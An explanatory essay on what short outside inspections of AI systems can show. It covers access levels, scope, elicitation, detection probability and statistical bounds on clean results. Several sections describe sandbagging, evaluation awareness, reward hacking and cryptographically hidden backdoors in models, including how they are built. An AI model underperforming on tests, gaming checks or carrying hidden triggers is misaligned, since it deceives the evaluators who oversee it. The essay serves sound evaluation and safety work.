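# What a short expert inspection can and cannot establish about an AI system

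## What a short inspection is and what kinds of conclusion it can offer

A short inspection is an expert review of an AI system that must end on a date the parties agree on in advance, usually days or a few weeks after it begins. The reviewers come from outside the company that built the system and work for government institutes, non-profits or commercial firms. The company often lets them in before it releases a new model, so that their findings can still affect the release. Companies have mostly arranged these reviews voluntarily, though law has begun to rely on outside scrutiny. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to independently audit their compliance with its rules. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also provides for outside evaluation.

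Suppose a company plans to release a new language model in three weeks. It gives four outside researchers an account for sending requests to the model, and asks them whether the model could help someone break into computer networks and whether its safeguards stop people who try to use it that way. The researchers spend three days getting their test software to work with the model, and lose another day when the company swaps in a newer version. In the time left, they run a set of prepared hacking exercises, write prompts by hand to try to get past the safeguards, read as many transcripts as they can, and write up their findings. On release day, the company includes two paragraphs of those findings in its own report on the model.

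How much weight those two paragraphs deserve depends on how long the inspection lasted, how much work the researchers put in, how much access they had, what they examined, and how much they relied on what the company told them.

### Calendar time and effort

Calendar time is the number of days between the first login and the deadline. The European code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but evaluators often get much less, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that reviewers with three weeks or less can often find only the obvious weaknesses. Such reviewers can run existing tests, but they usually lack the time to design new ones, adapt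 old ones to an unfamiliar model, or repeat runs that broke.

Effort is the work the reviewers do in that window, measured in person-hours, computing budget or number of attempts. Effort could once be estimated from the length of access, and Charnock and colleagues do this explicitly by assuming constant staffing, so that longer access means more expert hours. On that assumption, the four researchers in the sketch have about 480 hours between them, and rearranging the three weeks will not add many more.

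AI agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps using tools, now allow a short inspection to gather a lot of evidence. A team can start several hundred copies of an agent on Monday evening and have several hundred attempted attacks to examine on Tuesday, together with summaries by other agents that read the transcripts overnight. The work is then limited mostly by money. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from a group that evaluates AI models, drew on six days of on-site work by three people and roughly $400,000 of model usage.

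An hour of agent work isn't equivalent to an hour of expert work, though, because agents misread transcripts and can misread thousands of them in the same way. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science sets out best practice on behalf of a group of governments, recommends that evaluators who use AI scanners check the output against human labels on a representative sample. More money also can't fully make up for a short schedule, because reviewers have to wait for the company to answer questions or repair a test environment, and they can't design a second round of tests until they have understood the first.

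So the dates of an inspection are not very informative by themselves. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks evaluators to report the number of turns, attempts, and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the cost, and the wall-clock time.

### Access level

Access level means what the reviewers may use. The usual scale comes from software security, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets it out for AI. With black-box access, reviewers write inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word fragment. White-box access gives reviewers the whole model. They can examine its weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the values the network computes while producing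 an answer), and they can train it further to see what behaviour emerges. The paper uses a separate term, outside-the-box access, for documents and facts about how the company built and deploys the system.

Reviewers who can only query a system can test only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so their guesses about which inputs matter shape the result. They may also be unable to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it.

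The boundaries between the levels are blurry. Casper and colleagues count further training as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues put a basic form of it under grey-box. Their black-box level can also include a version of the model without safety training, which is much more than an ordinary customer gets. A list of what the reviewers could do is therefore more useful to a reader than the name of the level. According to Charnock and colleagues, as of January 2026 no outside evaluators had tried white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights the company keeps private. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that most outside evaluations have also had no access to the developers' live internal systems.

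Giving a reviewer plenty of one resource, such as documentation, doesn't make up for too little of another, such as time or access to the model. A reviewer with five days will not get through a thousand pages of internal documentation. A reviewer who can only query the model will get little help from the documentation in finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches the model to different behaviour.

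### Scope, and the difference between a model and a system

Scope covers which risks the reviewers examine and which version of the system they examine. The choice of risks is easier to report. According to a summary by UK AISI, its British counterpart, France's national institute for AI evaluation advises evaluators with limited time, computing power, access and expertise to first work out what is relevant to the decision at hand. Evaluators who do this will leave things out. For example, three weeks spent testing a system's hacking ability support no conclusion about biological weapons. This limit is obvious in the body of a report, but a headline can easily omit it.

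Identifying the version is harder. A model is the trained network. People use a deployed system built around it, with standing instructions from the company, tools such as a web browser, software that manages memory and retries, and safeguards that screen requests and answers. Under the definitions in the European *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a single "model" may have many versions, with different tools, safeguards or further training.

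Results from one version of a system are a poor guide to another. In a notice about outside tests of hacking ability, OpenAI (2026) explains that some of these tests deliberately lower the safeguards to measure the model's underlying ability. Success in such a test does not show that a member of the public could get the same help. Refusals from the finished product are also weak evidence of what the model could do for someone who gets around the filters.

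The system can also change during the review, which Charnock and colleagues count as a drawback of longer reviews. Over 20 business days, the company may alter the model so much that the reviewers end up with a different version from the one it releases. After release, the system gets new tools, filters and instructions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want every conclusion to come with the assumptions under which it holds. They use the term "abstraction error" for judging a part as though it were the whole.

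### Developer assurances

Reviewers rarely check everything themselves. A developer assurance is a statement by the company that they rely on without checking, for instance that the test version matches the release version. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own internal results. Such a statement may well be true, but part of the conclusion then depends on the company's word, and a reader should be able to see which part. In the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI audits, auditors at the lower levels rely more on what the company tells them.

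### What the reviewers do, and how a model can spoil it

Much of the work in the sketch is red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or misbehave. An input that defeats a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak. Many jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats the safeguards across a class of forbidden requests. It is a much more serious finding, because an attacker can reuse it and pass it on.

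The hacking exercises also require elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. A model in a bare test setup may fail at a task it could manage with clearer instructions, better tools, more computing power or some further training. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes elicitation as a series of experiments in which evaluators change the setup, record what changed and why, and run the test again. It also wants evaluators to tune the setup on one set of test items and report results on another, since otherwise they may have fitted the setup to the questions. The Network's definition doesn't require evaluators to aim for the most a model can do, while the European code's definition aims for the full range of ability that people can likely attain. The European definition seems safer for dangerous abilities, because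 attackers have no reason to stop at the default settings. Elicitation takes time, and it is one of the first parts of the work to be done less thoroughly when an inspection is short.

A model may also behave differently under test than it does in ordinary use. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by a model, for example when a high score might lead the company to block its release. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Either can occur without the other. For example, a model that recognises a test may do its best on the exercises and still behave more carefully than it would with a real user. Reviewers look for signs of awareness in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, where it sometimes remarks that the situation looks artificial. The Network warns that the absence of such remarks doesn't show that the model is unaware, and measuring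 awareness that a model does not put into words is still an open research problem.

### Three kinds of conclusion

At the end of the three weeks, the team might report three kinds of conclusion. An existence finding shows that a fault or an ability is present by giving an example, such as a way past the safeguards. A clean result means that the team looked for such an example and found none. A bound is a claim that a failure rate or an ability lies below some level, under stated assumptions, such as "fewer than one in a hundred attacks of this type succeed" or "the model cannot carry out a break-in that would take an expert more than a day". Press releases tend to restate clean results as bounds.

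One valid example is enough to support an existence finding. Suppose a researcher gets working break-in instructions from a model by presenting the request as a translation exercise. She can give the company the transcript, and the company can run it again. The finding doesn't depend on how long she searched or how skilled she is. But some examples are misleading. Alarming instructions may not work, and a model may pass a hacking exercise because someone left the answer file in the test environment. Evaluators call that shortcut reward hacking, and the model may lack the ability they meant to measure. Even a valid example doesn't establish how often the fault occurs.

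If the team finds nothing, the significance of that result depends on the team's detection probability, which is the chance that its inspection finds a weakness if there is one. Suppose fifty of a hundred systems have a weakness of this sort, and a different team inspects each system. If the teams have a detection probability of 90%, they catch 45 of the weaknesses and miss five. They report clean results for 55 systems, of which five, or one in eleven, have the weakness. If the teams have a detection probability of 20%, they catch ten and miss 40. They then report clean results for 90 systems, of which 40, or four in nine, have the weakness. In both cases, the clean reports say that three weeks of testing found no way past the safeguards. But the chance of a weakness was one in two before the inspection, so a clean result from a team with a 20% detection probability barely lowers it.

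Setting a bound requires the same knowledge in more detail. Suppose the researchers send 300 attacks and a scoring program flags none of the answers as harmful. They can use probability theory to calculate an upper bound on the success rate of attacks like these. But if the program recognises only half of the harmful answers, they have to double the bound. And if the attacks were milder than the ones a determined criminal would try, the bound applies only to mild attacks.

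Claims about ability work the same way. Completing a hard exercise by legitimate means shows that a model can do it, but failing shows only that the model did not complete it with these tools and this budget. When scores are still rising as the budget grows, OpenAI advises evaluators to present the result as a lower-bound estimate rather than a measured ceiling. To claim a ceiling, reviewers need separate reasons to think that their elicitation came close to the model's limit and that the model was not sandbagging.

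Inspectors seldom know their probability of detecting a flaw, because nobody has a list of the ones they missed. The most direct way to measure it is to plant flaws in a system, send in inspectors who don't know where the flaws are, and count how many they find. The resulting figure applies only to flaws that resemble the planted ones.

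## What probability theory says about finding nothing

Reviewers who have even a rough estimate of their detection probability can calculate what a clean result is worth. Call the probability of a fault before the inspection p, and the detection probability d. A clean result can come about in two ways. Either the fault is there and the reviewers miss it, which has probability p(1 − d), or there is no fault, which has probability 1 − p. These add up to 1 − pd, so the probability of a fault after a clean result is

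p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

This applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. It assumes that reviewers never report a fault that isn't there, which is reasonable if they have to produce a working example.

Suppose a team puts the chance that a system has a universal jailbreak at 30%, and expects to find one 60% of the time if it exists. Finding nothing lowers the chance to 0.12/0.82, or about 15%. If the detection probability were only 10%, the chance would still be 28%, and if it were 95%, the chance would fall to 2%. To get below 1%, the team would need a detection probability of nearly 98%, which few teams could defend.

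The effect of repeated inspections is easier to see in odds. A clean result multiplies the odds of a fault by 1 − d. At d = 0.6, odds of 3 to 7 become 1.2 to 7, and a second clean inspection would bring them to 0.48 to 7, a chance of about 6%. The second multiplication is valid only if the second team is no more likely to miss the fault when the first team has missed it. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the same problem in software that separate teams write in several versions, so that one version can compensate for mistakes in another. Some inputs are hard for every team, so the versions tend to fail on the same ones. Two red teams that have read the same papers and start from the same collection of prompts will probably also tend to miss the same faults.

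Repeated clean inspections are weaker evidence when the detection probability, d, is unknown. Suppose the reviewers think d is equally likely to be 10% or 95%. For one inspection they can use the average, 52.5%, and a clean result lowers their probability that the problem exists from 30% to 17%. A second clean result from a team using the same methods lowers it only to 15%, because the first result already suggested that the methods might be poor. If the two teams' chances of detecting the problem had been independent, the second result would have lowered it to 9%.

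### The rule of three

Many faults in a language model appear on only some attempts, because the model can answer the same request differently each time. Reviewers who have seen no failures still want to know how high the failure rate could be. If each trial fails independently with probability q, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value that makes this chance 5%. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n.

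Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this rule of three to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who had seen no disastrous complication from a procedure in more than 30 patients. With fewer patients, the approximation is rough. After ten operations without a complication, it gives an upper bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

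By this rule, 300 clean trials give an upper bound of 1%. A system that answers a million requests a day could fail 10,000 times a day and stay within that bound. The reviewers would need three million clean trials to lower the bound to one failure a day.

The table below combines this with the Bayes calculation. The reviewers initially estimate a 30% chance that the system has a certain fault, then run 300 random trials and see no failure.

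| How often the fault shows itself | Failures per million requests | Chance that 300 trials reveal it | Chance of the fault after 300 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 request in 100 | 10,000 | 95% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 26% | 24% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 3% | 29% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.3% | 30% |

So the same test is strong evidence against a common fault but almost no evidence against a rare one, even though the rare fault would still cause ten failures a day.

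The "95%" means that if the true rate were above 1%, fewer than one in twenty tests of this size would find nothing. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%. That conclusion also requires a starting belief about the rate. Reviewers who began by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would end up about 95% sure that it was below 1%, but hardly anyone starts with that belief about a real system.

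People also make mistakes when they combine these bounds. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that doing so compounds the rule's built-in pessimism. Suppose the reviewers run 300 clean trials in each of ten categories of forbidden request. Averaging the ten bounds gives 1% for an even mix of the categories, but the 3,000 clean trials together support a bound of 0.1% for that mix. The bound for any single category is still 1%, so the reviewers need to say whether they are reporting the bound for the mix or for a single category.

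### Why testing alone can't show very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini applied this arithmetic to software that people's lives depend on. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once every ten billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would expect to wait 114 years, and they would need more than one failure for a good estimate.

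Fixing faults as they are found helps less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from testing a command and control system, where engineers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures are found early, and the rest take longer and longer to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from one program's first six repairs and estimated that the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years to find. Engineers would have to remove that bug too to reach the airliner standard.

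A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the most direct evidence that it worked is a fresh run of trials on the repaired version. If the company retrains its model in the second week of a short inspection to block a jailbreak, the reviewers can't simply add the first week's clean trials to those run on the retrained model.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they could test it to the airliner standard in 16 days. Butler and Finelli thought such systems rare and outside the subject of their paper. A flight control computer takes in ten or more inputs a second, and testers can't run it much faster than that. A language model is easier to test in this respect because its requests are separate. Reviewers can send thousands at once,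 so a well-funded team could run three million trials.

When reviewers can run millions of trials, the scoring becomes the weak point. Looking back on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubts had moved to the test equipment and the means of deciding whether an output is correct. If the reviewers' scoring program can't recognise one kind of harmful answer, it will miss that kind in three million trials as surely as in 300.

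### Bringing in other evidence

Bayesians usually reply that reviewers have more evidence than the test, because they also know how the company built the system and how earlier versions behaved. Littlewood and Strigini, who were Bayesians themselves, had worked out how much this knowledge can help. They calculated that someone with no prior view who has watched a program run for t₀ hours without failure should give a probability of t₀/(t + t₀) to another t hours without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, that person should expect an even chance of another 1,000.

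They then asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after the same 1,000 failure-free hours, that the program had an even chance of running for a million more. In one of their examples, the observer had to give it a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test began, so the test added hardly anything to the observer's confidence.

A good track record helps less than people tend to assume. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nobody had a prior view of its success rate, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good releases, the next one still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. The formula also assumes that the new product is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar software products are.

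*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes a stronger case for using prior evidence. It argues that different priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting advice, and that a deliberately cautious 95% bound may backfire when someone uses it in a later decision. It prefers that analysts be candid about what they know and report the whole range of uncertainty. This seems right when the prior comes from data, such as the results from thousands of patients who have already taken a closely related drug. It's less helpful when the prior is mostly the developer's confidence in its own methods, because the conclusion will then mostly reflect that confidence.

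Prior evidence can also count against a system. Suppose reviewers found a universal jailbreak in each of a company's last five models. By the same formula, the chance that the sixth has one is 6/7, or 86%. If a team with a detection probability of 60% finds nothing, the chance falls only to 71%. A reader who saw the clean result without the history would probably guess a much lower figure.

How strong a claim reviewers can support about software, and with how much confidence, depends on the system and on how much testing they can do. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini rejected some readers' interpretation that they had set a fixed limit on what anyone can show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though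 probably not in every case. Where they can't, designers can rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant also needs separate safety mechanisms.

### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Reviewers can also learn more from each trial than whether it failed. A trial that ends without a failure may have had almost no chance of failing, or it may have had a one in a thousand chance. With a language model, reviewers can often estimate that chance by running the same request many times or by using the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs.

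In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that a model would respond to each request in a test set with some unwanted behaviour, such as help with making a dangerous chemical. The highest of these probabilities rose in a regular way as the number of requests grew. By extending this trend, the researchers could predict risks for up to about a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. Their method improves on the rule of three, which ignores near misses.

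*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies small models and outputs so rare that random sampling would almost never produce them. The best results came from importance sampling, in which researchers pick inputs that are likely to cause the output and then correct for having picked them too often.

Both methods need the tests to show some sign of the failure. A forecast detects a failure that becomes gradually more likely as requests get closer to the dangerous kind. It will miss a backdoor that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged until one exact phrase appears, because none of the tested requests will show a raised probability of failure.

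### Where the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a random sample of the requests the system will get in use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and that nobody knows how to use a reliability figure from one environment to work out the figure for another. Suppose that a tenth of a system's real requests are in languages the reviewers didn't test. Their 300 trials without a failure put a 1% upper bound on the failure rate for the other nine tenths, but no bound on the rate for the untested languages. In the worst case, the system fails on almost 11% of all requests.

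Attackers don't sample at random. An inspector who runs 300 random trials will almost certainly miss a weakness that only one prompt in 100,000 triggers. Someone who can make 300,000 random attempts has about a 95% chance of finding it, and a skilled attacker will need far fewer. Once an attacker has a prompt that works, the failure rate for ordinary requests no longer matters, so the risk depends on how much work it takes to find that prompt.

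Reviewers often reach 300 trials by writing ten requests and rewording each thirty times. If the rewordings of a request all succeed or fail together, the reviewers have effectively run ten trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26% rather than 1%. Failures can also cluster in use, so a model with a very low average failure rate may fail constantly on one customer's documents. Butler and Finelli assume in their calculations that the chance of failure stays the same from one input to the next, and they warn that a system where it changes over time would need even more testing. An AI agent is such a system, since it can carry an early mistake through hours of later work.

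### From sampling to searching

Good red teamers behave more like attackers, following up whatever looks promising, so their attempts are far from a random sample. The useful question for them is whether further searching is likely to find anything new.

Suppose a team has made n attempts and sorted its successes into kinds. The chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is roughly the number of kinds the team has seen exactly once, divided by n. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

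Suppose each attempt has probability r of producing a certain kind of jailbreak. The chance that this kind stays hidden for n attempts and appears on the next is r(1 − r)ⁿ. The chance that it appears exactly once in n attempts is nr(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same as the first expression when divided by n. Adding up both expressions over all kinds, seen and unseen, gives the estimate: the chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by n.

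For example, a team tries 500 times to get past the safeguards and succeeds 40 times, in 12 different ways, five of which worked only once. The estimated chance that the next attempt finds a new way is 5/500, or 1%, so another hundred attempts should find about one more. If every method had worked several times, the team would have better grounds for thinking it had found nearly everything this kind of search can find.

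After a clean result, no kind of fault has been seen exactly once, so the estimate is zero. That is too optimistic, and the team has to go back to the rule of three. The estimate also depends on how the team sorts its findings, and it holds only while the team keeps searching in the same way. A new technique or a new person can suddenly change it. It gives the chance of a discovery, but not how many faults remain or how bad they are. To estimate the number remaining, statisticians have a related method, capture–recapture, which uses the overlap between different inspectors' lists.

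Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how the computing power needed to find bugs grows as more are found. Fuzzing is a form of automated testing that runs a program on enormous numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. They ran two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. With twice as many machines, they could find the known bugs in half the time. But to find more bugs in the same time, they needed exponentially more machines. If finding one new bug within 24 hours took twice as many machines, finding ten would take about a thousand times as many. Böhme and Falk compare this to collecting baseball cards, where the first few are easy to get and each new one is harder.

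An inspection team that goes from a hundred copies of an AI agent to a thousand will likewise get the easy findings sooner, perhaps in an afternoon, but it may get only a few extra ones. However, the fuzzing result applies to running more of the same fuzzer, which searches fairly blindly. An agent that studies its failed attempts and thinks of a new approach can do better than the curve. A team with money to spare should probably spend some of it on different methods as well as more copies.

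### Faults that no efficient test can find

In some cases no practical amount of searching is enough. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that someone who trains a model can hide a backdoor in it that no efficient test will detect. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which includes nearly any test that people could run in practice.

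"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for deciding on loans. The bank tests the model on sample applications and finds it accurate. But the firm has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It can then sell this service to applicants.

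One version of the backdoor defeats reviewers with black-box access. It relies on digital signatures, which let the holder of a secret key sign a message so that anybody can check the signature but nobody else can forge it. The firm adds a signature checker to the model, which treats part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. Ordinary applications don't contain a valid signature, so the model handles them normally. When the firm inserts one, the checker sets the answer instead.

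Without the key, finding even one input that sets off the backdoor amounts to forging a signature. With only black-box access, the reviewers' detection probability is practically zero whether they have three days, three years or a thousand agents, so a clean result leaves p in the Bayes formula practically unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checker from someone who reads the weights, so reviewers with white-box access might notice it, but they still couldn't work out an input that triggers the backdoor.

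In another version, no efficient method can distinguish the tampered network from an untampered one, even if reviewers also have the weights and the training data. This version works on a simpler network with one hidden layer, whose weights the training program picks at random and then keeps fixed. The attacker runs the prescribed training program on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. These look like ordinary random numbers but contain a hidden pattern, and adding the secret key to an input reverses the network's answer.

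This stronger concealment makes the key easier to steal. Anyone who sees an altered input next to the original can get the key by subtracting one from the other, whereas seeing the signature backdoor in use doesn't help anyone make new altered inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also call the better-hidden backdoor a proof of concept. They showed that the signature backdoor can survive further training, but left open whether the better-hidden one can. Both results concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and neither proves that a large language model trained in the usual way could contain a backdoor invisible to someone with full access.

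### Whether the assumptions still hold

The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, which nobody has proved. In 2026, AI systems overturned several assumptions of this kind, so the ones these proofs rely on are worth checking.

The signature backdoor needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, which the American standards agency NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. An attacker can build the backdoor from essentially any secure signature scheme, so breaking some schemes doesn't rule it out. Ruling it out would require every one-way function to fail, which would also make secure digital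 signatures impossible.

The better-hidden backdoor depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. This assumption came under closer scrutiny in November 2026, when Anthropic published a new quantum method for attacking some lattice problems. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that cryptographers use both generic lattices and structured ones, whose extra algebraic properties make them more efficient. The new method exploits that structure. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and that some of its other results strengthened the case for them. The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues assumes that problems on lattices without special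 structure are hard, so it still stands.

They also built a similar backdoor for ReLU networks, a very common type, and its security depends on a problem called planted clique. In this problem, a coin toss decides whether each pair in a large set of points is linked. Someone may then secretly pick some of the points and link every one of them to every other. The task is to tell whether anyone has done this. It becomes hard when the secret group is much smaller than the square root of the total number of points, and *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that decades of effort have produced no efficient method for groups that small. Cryptographers were still relying on this assumed hardness in November 2026, when *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) presented a new encryption scheme based on it.

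Defenders can do more against backdoors that attackers install by slipping bad examples into the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if the secret trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels on those examples, a defender with full access can reconstruct the rule from as many labelled examples as the attacker used. Training the model on the poisoned data already amounts to learning the rule, so the defender can repeat the process. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, the attack and the reconstruction both worked when the rule was simple and both failed when it was hard to learn.

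Kaneko's proof is less useful for a short inspection than it sounds. It assumes the defender already has examples labelled to show which inputs trigger the backdoor, and reviewers who don't know whether there is a backdoor won't have any. The proof also excludes attackers who can edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, which is how the undetectable backdoors are inserted.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that don't depend on finding the backdoor. A user can add random noise to each input and average the answers, which blocks triggers that rely on very small changes to the input but not larger ones. Or the trainer can prove that the training ran as agreed, with random numbers that the trainer didn't choose. The proof has to be made during training, so reviewers who arrive three weeks before release can check it only if the company has kept one. Otherwise, they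 have to rely on the company's account of who had access to the training.

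## Experiments on how many defects software inspectors find

Reviewers need some idea of their detection probability to apply the Bayes calculation to a clean result. Software engineers have tried to measure something similar since the 1970s. In a software inspection, a few programmers read a colleague's code or design and look for defects before the program goes into use. Researchers can then compare the inspectors' list with the defects found later, or with defects they knew about from the start.

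### How Fagan got 82%

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the inspections that IBM had introduced. About four people take part, led by a moderator who ideally comes from another project. They study the material separately and then meet. One of them explains the program aloud, covering every piece of logic at least once, and the others point out any errors they see. They don't try to solve the problems in the meeting, because a team works best with one objective at a time.

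Fagan's best-known figure comes from a program that two programmers wrote for the insurer Aetna in 1975. It had 4,439 statements, not counting comments. Inspections of the design and the code found 38 errors per thousand statements. Early testing found another eight per thousand, and the acceptance test and six months of use found none. So the inspectors caught 38 of every 46 errors, or 82%.

The 46 covers only errors that somebody noticed. Some faults cause a failure so rarely that six months of use would probably not reveal them. If the program had another ten such errors per thousand statements, the inspectors caught 38 of 56, or 68%. Any figure calculated this way can only fall as more defects are found later, so it depends partly on when people stop counting. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) lists a later figure of 93% for a 6,000-line program at IBM,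 and one of 70% for a project at Bull, where the count stopped at the end of system testing. *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) mentions claims of between 50% and 90%.

These percentages are also averages over many defects, whereas the detection probability in the Bayes formula is for one particular fault. Suppose a program has 50 defects, 40 that any careful reader would spot and ten that appear only when two processes run in an unlucky order. Inspectors who find all 40 and none of the ten have found 80% of the defects, but the absence of timing faults from their report is no evidence that the program has none.

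### Programs with known defects

If researchers know a program's defects before they give it to inspectors, they don't have to estimate the total. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) used this method with 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students. The four small programs in the study had 34 faults in all. Most were mistakes the original programmers had made, and the researchers planted others.

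Each person applied three techniques. In code reading, they worked out what each part of the program did, used this to describe the whole program, and compared that description with the specification. In functional testing, they wrote test inputs from the specification and ran the program, much as a black-box reviewer tests an AI system. In structural testing, they studied the code and chose inputs that would run every statement.

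The professionals found the most faults, and found them fastest, by reading the code. Functional testing came second. Reading did best even though the professionals had mostly used functional testing in their own work and the code had no comments to help a reader. The students' results were less clear. In one group, reading and functional testing did equally well and both beat structural testing, while in the other group no technique stood out.

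The techniques also found different faults. Reading was better at finding interface faults, where parts of a program don't fit together, and functional testing was better at finding control faults, where the program takes the wrong path. So a team's choice of technique partly determines which faults it misses.

Basili and Selby also asked participants to estimate what percentage of the faults they had found. The code readers' estimates were the most accurate and the functional testers' were the least. This is a concern for black-box reviews of AI systems, because the reviewers are in much the same position as the functional testers when they judge how much they have missed.

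Knight and Myers planted 45 defects in a program of more than 4,000 lines, according to a review by Porter and colleagues. Fourteen graduate students inspected the program in four phases, each aimed at one class of defect, and found 30 of the 45 in 66 person-hours. This two-thirds rate probably overstates how well the method works, because the researchers had chosen types of defect that the four phases should catch.

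In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application whose vulnerabilities the researchers already knew. None of the developers found all the vulnerabilities, and more experienced developers were not reliably more effective.

### A live experiment on team size

Small programs and student inspectors may be a poor guide to professional work. For *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (1997), Porter, Siy and colleagues therefore ran their experiment in a real project at Lucent Technologies, where developers were writing a compiler for the software of a telephone switch. The experiment lasted 18 months and covered 88 inspections of more than 55,000 lines of new code.

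They drew the reviewers from a pool of 11 experienced developers, six from the project and five from elsewhere in the company. Whenever a piece of code of about 300 lines was ready, a researcher who had joined the team randomly assigned it to one or two inspection sessions, with one, two or four reviewers in each. When there were two sessions, a different team inspected the code in each, and the code's author either had to repair the defects the first team found before the second session or wasn't allowed to. The researchers left out double sessions with four reviewers each because they would have cost too much.

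The reviewers had no checklists or special roles. They each read the code alone and then met with the author to go through it. The researcher attended 125 of the 130 meetings and later interviewed the authors about their repairs. This let the team separate defects that would make the program behave wrongly from complaints about style. Only 18% of the issues from the meetings were true defects. Another 60% concerned readability or coding standards, and the author found nothing to change for the remaining 22%.

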